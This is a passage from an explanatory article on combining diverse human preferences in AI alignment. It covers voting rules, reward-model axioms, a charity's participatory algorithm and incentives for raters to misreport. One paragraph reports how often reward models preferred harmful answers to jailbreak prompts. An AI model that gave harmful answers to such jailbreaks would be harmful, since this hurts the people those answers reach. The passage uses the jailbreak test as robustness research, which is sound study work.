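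These guarantees are for the worst case, and Nash learning doesn't always do better than pooling. With the first set of utilities, it would choose the café, worth 0.6 on average, while pooling would choose the laundry, worth 0.94.

### Learning more about the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to ask each person more than one question. Suppose half the tenants' answers favour a bench and half favour a flower bed. The tenants might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer the bench and the other half the flower bed. If the association asked each tenant twice, indifferent tenants would often contradict themselves, while those with strong views rarely would. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences. The time people take to answer can also show how strongly they feel.

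When developers have only pooled comparisons, they can still try to detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then checked whether each reward model could be fooled by jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

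| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled as usual | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using the low end of each answer's range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of their range of scores penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. This nearly halved the failures on jailbreaks and only slightly reduced accuracy on helpfulness. But the disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about people whose values differ.

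### Choosing a different voting rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, argues that developers should use the theory of voting to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. One way to do this is to state what a good rule must do and test training methods against it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, use two main requirements:

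- **Pareto optimality.** This is Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences, applied to scores.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent it, the scores follow that ranking.

The Borda count meets the first requirement but not the second, because its ranking in the shop example differs from the majority ranking of café, laundry, bicycle store. Ge and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting scores can fail both requirements when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores an answer by adding up its features with a fixed weight for each.

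A method can ignore a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the association scores flats by how central and how light they are, and all tenants prefer the lighter of two otherwise identical flats. If the central flats that most tenants like also happen to be dark, a small negative weight on light may improve the fit to all the other comparisons. The model will then give the lighter of two otherwise identical flats a lower score.

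Using only the majority's choice on each pair doesn't solve this. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule of that kind sometimes violates Pareto optimality. They designed a more complicated rule that meets both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the requirements less often than the usual method on artificial and real data. Making it efficient for large numbers of answers is still an open problem.

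### Separate models and deliberation

A chatbot can give different answers to different people, so its developers don't always need a single winner. Some researchers sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each. Halpern and co-authors instead look for a small set of reward models that together reproduce the pooled win rates. In the shop example, the only mixture of rankings that fits has 60% of people ranking the options A, B, C and 40% ranking them B, C, A, so the method could find both groups without knowing who gave which answer. With more options, several mixtures may fit equally well.

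A chatbot with several reward models can show users more than one answer, find out which model suits each user, or vary its answers in proportion to the sizes of the groups. Developers can go further and adapt the reward model to each person. Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Adapting to each person also doesn't help the association, which has only one shop.

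Deliberation may help with shared decisions like that. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find common ground, and other systems that support collective discussion. If the tenants talked to one another, the people upstairs could explain how much the noise would bother them. Someone might also suggest a café that closes at six, which wasn't an option in the survey. But confident speakers may have more influence in a discussion than in a survey.

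### Letting people's models vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried a mixture of these ideas with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations such as food pantries. Staff dispatchers decided where each donation went, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so poorer areas can miss out.

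Over a year, 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations took part, and 15 completed all the individual sessions. Each of them built two models of how they thought the charity should choose recipients. They trained one by comparing pairs of possible recipients, and wrote the other by giving points for factors such as poverty and travel time. Ten of the 15 then chose the trained model as the one that represented them better.

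When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three staff members took part, so each of their models had about 15 votes out of 100. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with an explanation of their scores, and makes the final decision.

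In a test on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants said they trusted the algorithm and thought it fair because so many people had helped to build it. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

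The interviews in *WeBuildAI* also show that people's answers depended on how they were asked. One staff member emphasised income and poverty when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model trained on her comparisons because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter chose his written rules, although they matched only 76% of his comparisons and the trained model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A program that relied only on comparisons would have counted his rules as wrong wherever the two disagreed.

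The people who ate the food had no models of their own, so the staff of recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants were also volunteers, and all but one were white. The researchers planned to recruit more widely next, which matters because a fair count of votes can't represent people who never took part.

### When it pays to lie

All these methods assume that people answer honestly, which is a strong assumption. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if people can have any ranking and at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards someone for lying.

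Suppose only five tenants vote on the shop. Viktor and two others rank the options A, B, C, and the two tenants upstairs rank them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, Viktor can gain by pretending to like the laundry least.

| | Café | Laundry | Bicycle store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points if everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Points if Viktor reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If the association settles ties by tossing a coin, Viktor now has an even chance of getting his café. With the first set of utilities, his expected utility rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the average for all five tenants falls from 0.94 to 0.77. Among thousands of tenants, a single lie would rarely change the result, but the café would win outright if just over a third of its supporters told the same lie.

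People can also exaggerate when a program infers how much they care about each feature. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can adapt to flats. One flat scores 0.5 for space and 0.5 for light, and another scores 0.75 for space and 0 for light. Viktor cares only about space and Irena only about light. If both answer honestly, the program picks the first flat, because its total value to them is 1, against 0.75 for the second. But suppose Viktor answers as if he disliked light as much as he likes space. The program then infers that the first flat is worth 0 to him, which lowers its total to 0.5, so it picks the second. This raises Viktor's actual value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Irena's from 0.5 to 0.

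Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one person who lies about their preferences can make the result of an existing method almost worthless to the group. But they also prove that a method that never rewards lying can guarantee a group of *k* people at most 1/*k* of the best possible total, which is 10% for ten people. The reason comes from earlier work by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Such a method must either follow one person, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

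They therefore propose a method that leaves only a small incentive to lie. It estimates the weight each person gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. If five people's weights for light are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last person can claim 500 and raise the average from 3 to 102, but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates may be wrong, the method judges each choice by the worst result within their margin of error. The most that anyone can gain by lying roughly halves each time the number of comparisons per person quadruples. As the numbers of people and comparisons grow, the result approaches the best possible.

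These guarantees require strong assumptions. Everyone's reward function must be linear, and the program must be able to adjust each feature independently, which is impossible if all the association's central flats are dark. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people on either side of it feel. If three of five people give gardens a weight of 0 and the other two give them 1, the median is 0 even though the average is 0.4.

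Another approach is to make people lose something by lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistance game in which a robot watches several people act and then tries to maximise the total of their rewards. The people no longer share a goal with the robot, because each would like it to favour them. The paper shows that a computer can quickly work out the most advantageous way for someone to mislead a common type of learning program, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the program.

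People have less reason to mislead the robot if their own actions also matter to them. Suppose the association decides what to build by seeing which shared rooms tenants already use. A tenant who wanted to exaggerate their love of exercise would have to spend their evenings in the gym. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always people's best strategy if they care enough about the direct results of what they do. A smaller stake in those results also helps. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of cases in which someone could gain by lying fell from a third to a ninth when people cared as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the outcome of the vote.

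The association could also charge tenants for expressing a strong preference, but a rich tenant might pay more for a mild preference than a poor one could for an urgent need. Watching which rooms tenants use avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether those who can't manage the stairs to the gym would want to use it.
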